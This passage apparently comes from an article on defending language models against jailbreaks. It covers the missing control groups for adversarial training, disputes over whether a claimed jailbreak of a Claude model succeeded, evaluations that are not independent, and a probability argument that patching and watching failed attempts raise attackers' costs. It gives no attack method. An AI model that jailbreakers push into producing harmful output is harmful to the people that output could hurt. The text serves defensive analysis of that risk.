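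None of these releases has a proper control group. A new version typically differs from the old one in its general abilities, its training data and the safeguards around it, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the training on attacks contributed. Xhonneux and colleagues could answer that question for a small model by repeating the fine-tuning without attacks. A developer could run the same comparison on a commercial model and publish both results, but the accounts described here don't include one.

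Attackers also change as they gain better tools, learn from one another and respond to prizes. A longer wait until the next failure may therefore reflect either a stronger defence or less interest in breaking it. Researchers and developers can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek. Testing isn't always independent of the model being tested. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate that model.

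### Why raising the attacker's costs can be enough

A patch that leaves some attacks working can still prevent most of the harm, especially if the developer watches for failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each failure carries a 2% chance that the developer notices and permanently blocks the attacker. The attacker then has a 72% chance of succeeding before being blocked. If a patch lowers the success rate per attempt to 0.2%, that chance falls to 9%. Many attackers would also give up earlier because the expected gain would no longer justify the effort.

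Repeated patching works best when a single failure does little damage. Peng and colleagues point out that the developer then has time to notice an attack and respond before serious harm builds up. The developer also has time if an attacker needs a long series of answers from a jailbroken model. But if one answer could directly cause great harm, a patch made afterwards comes too late. Patching is also less effective when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because other attackers can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.
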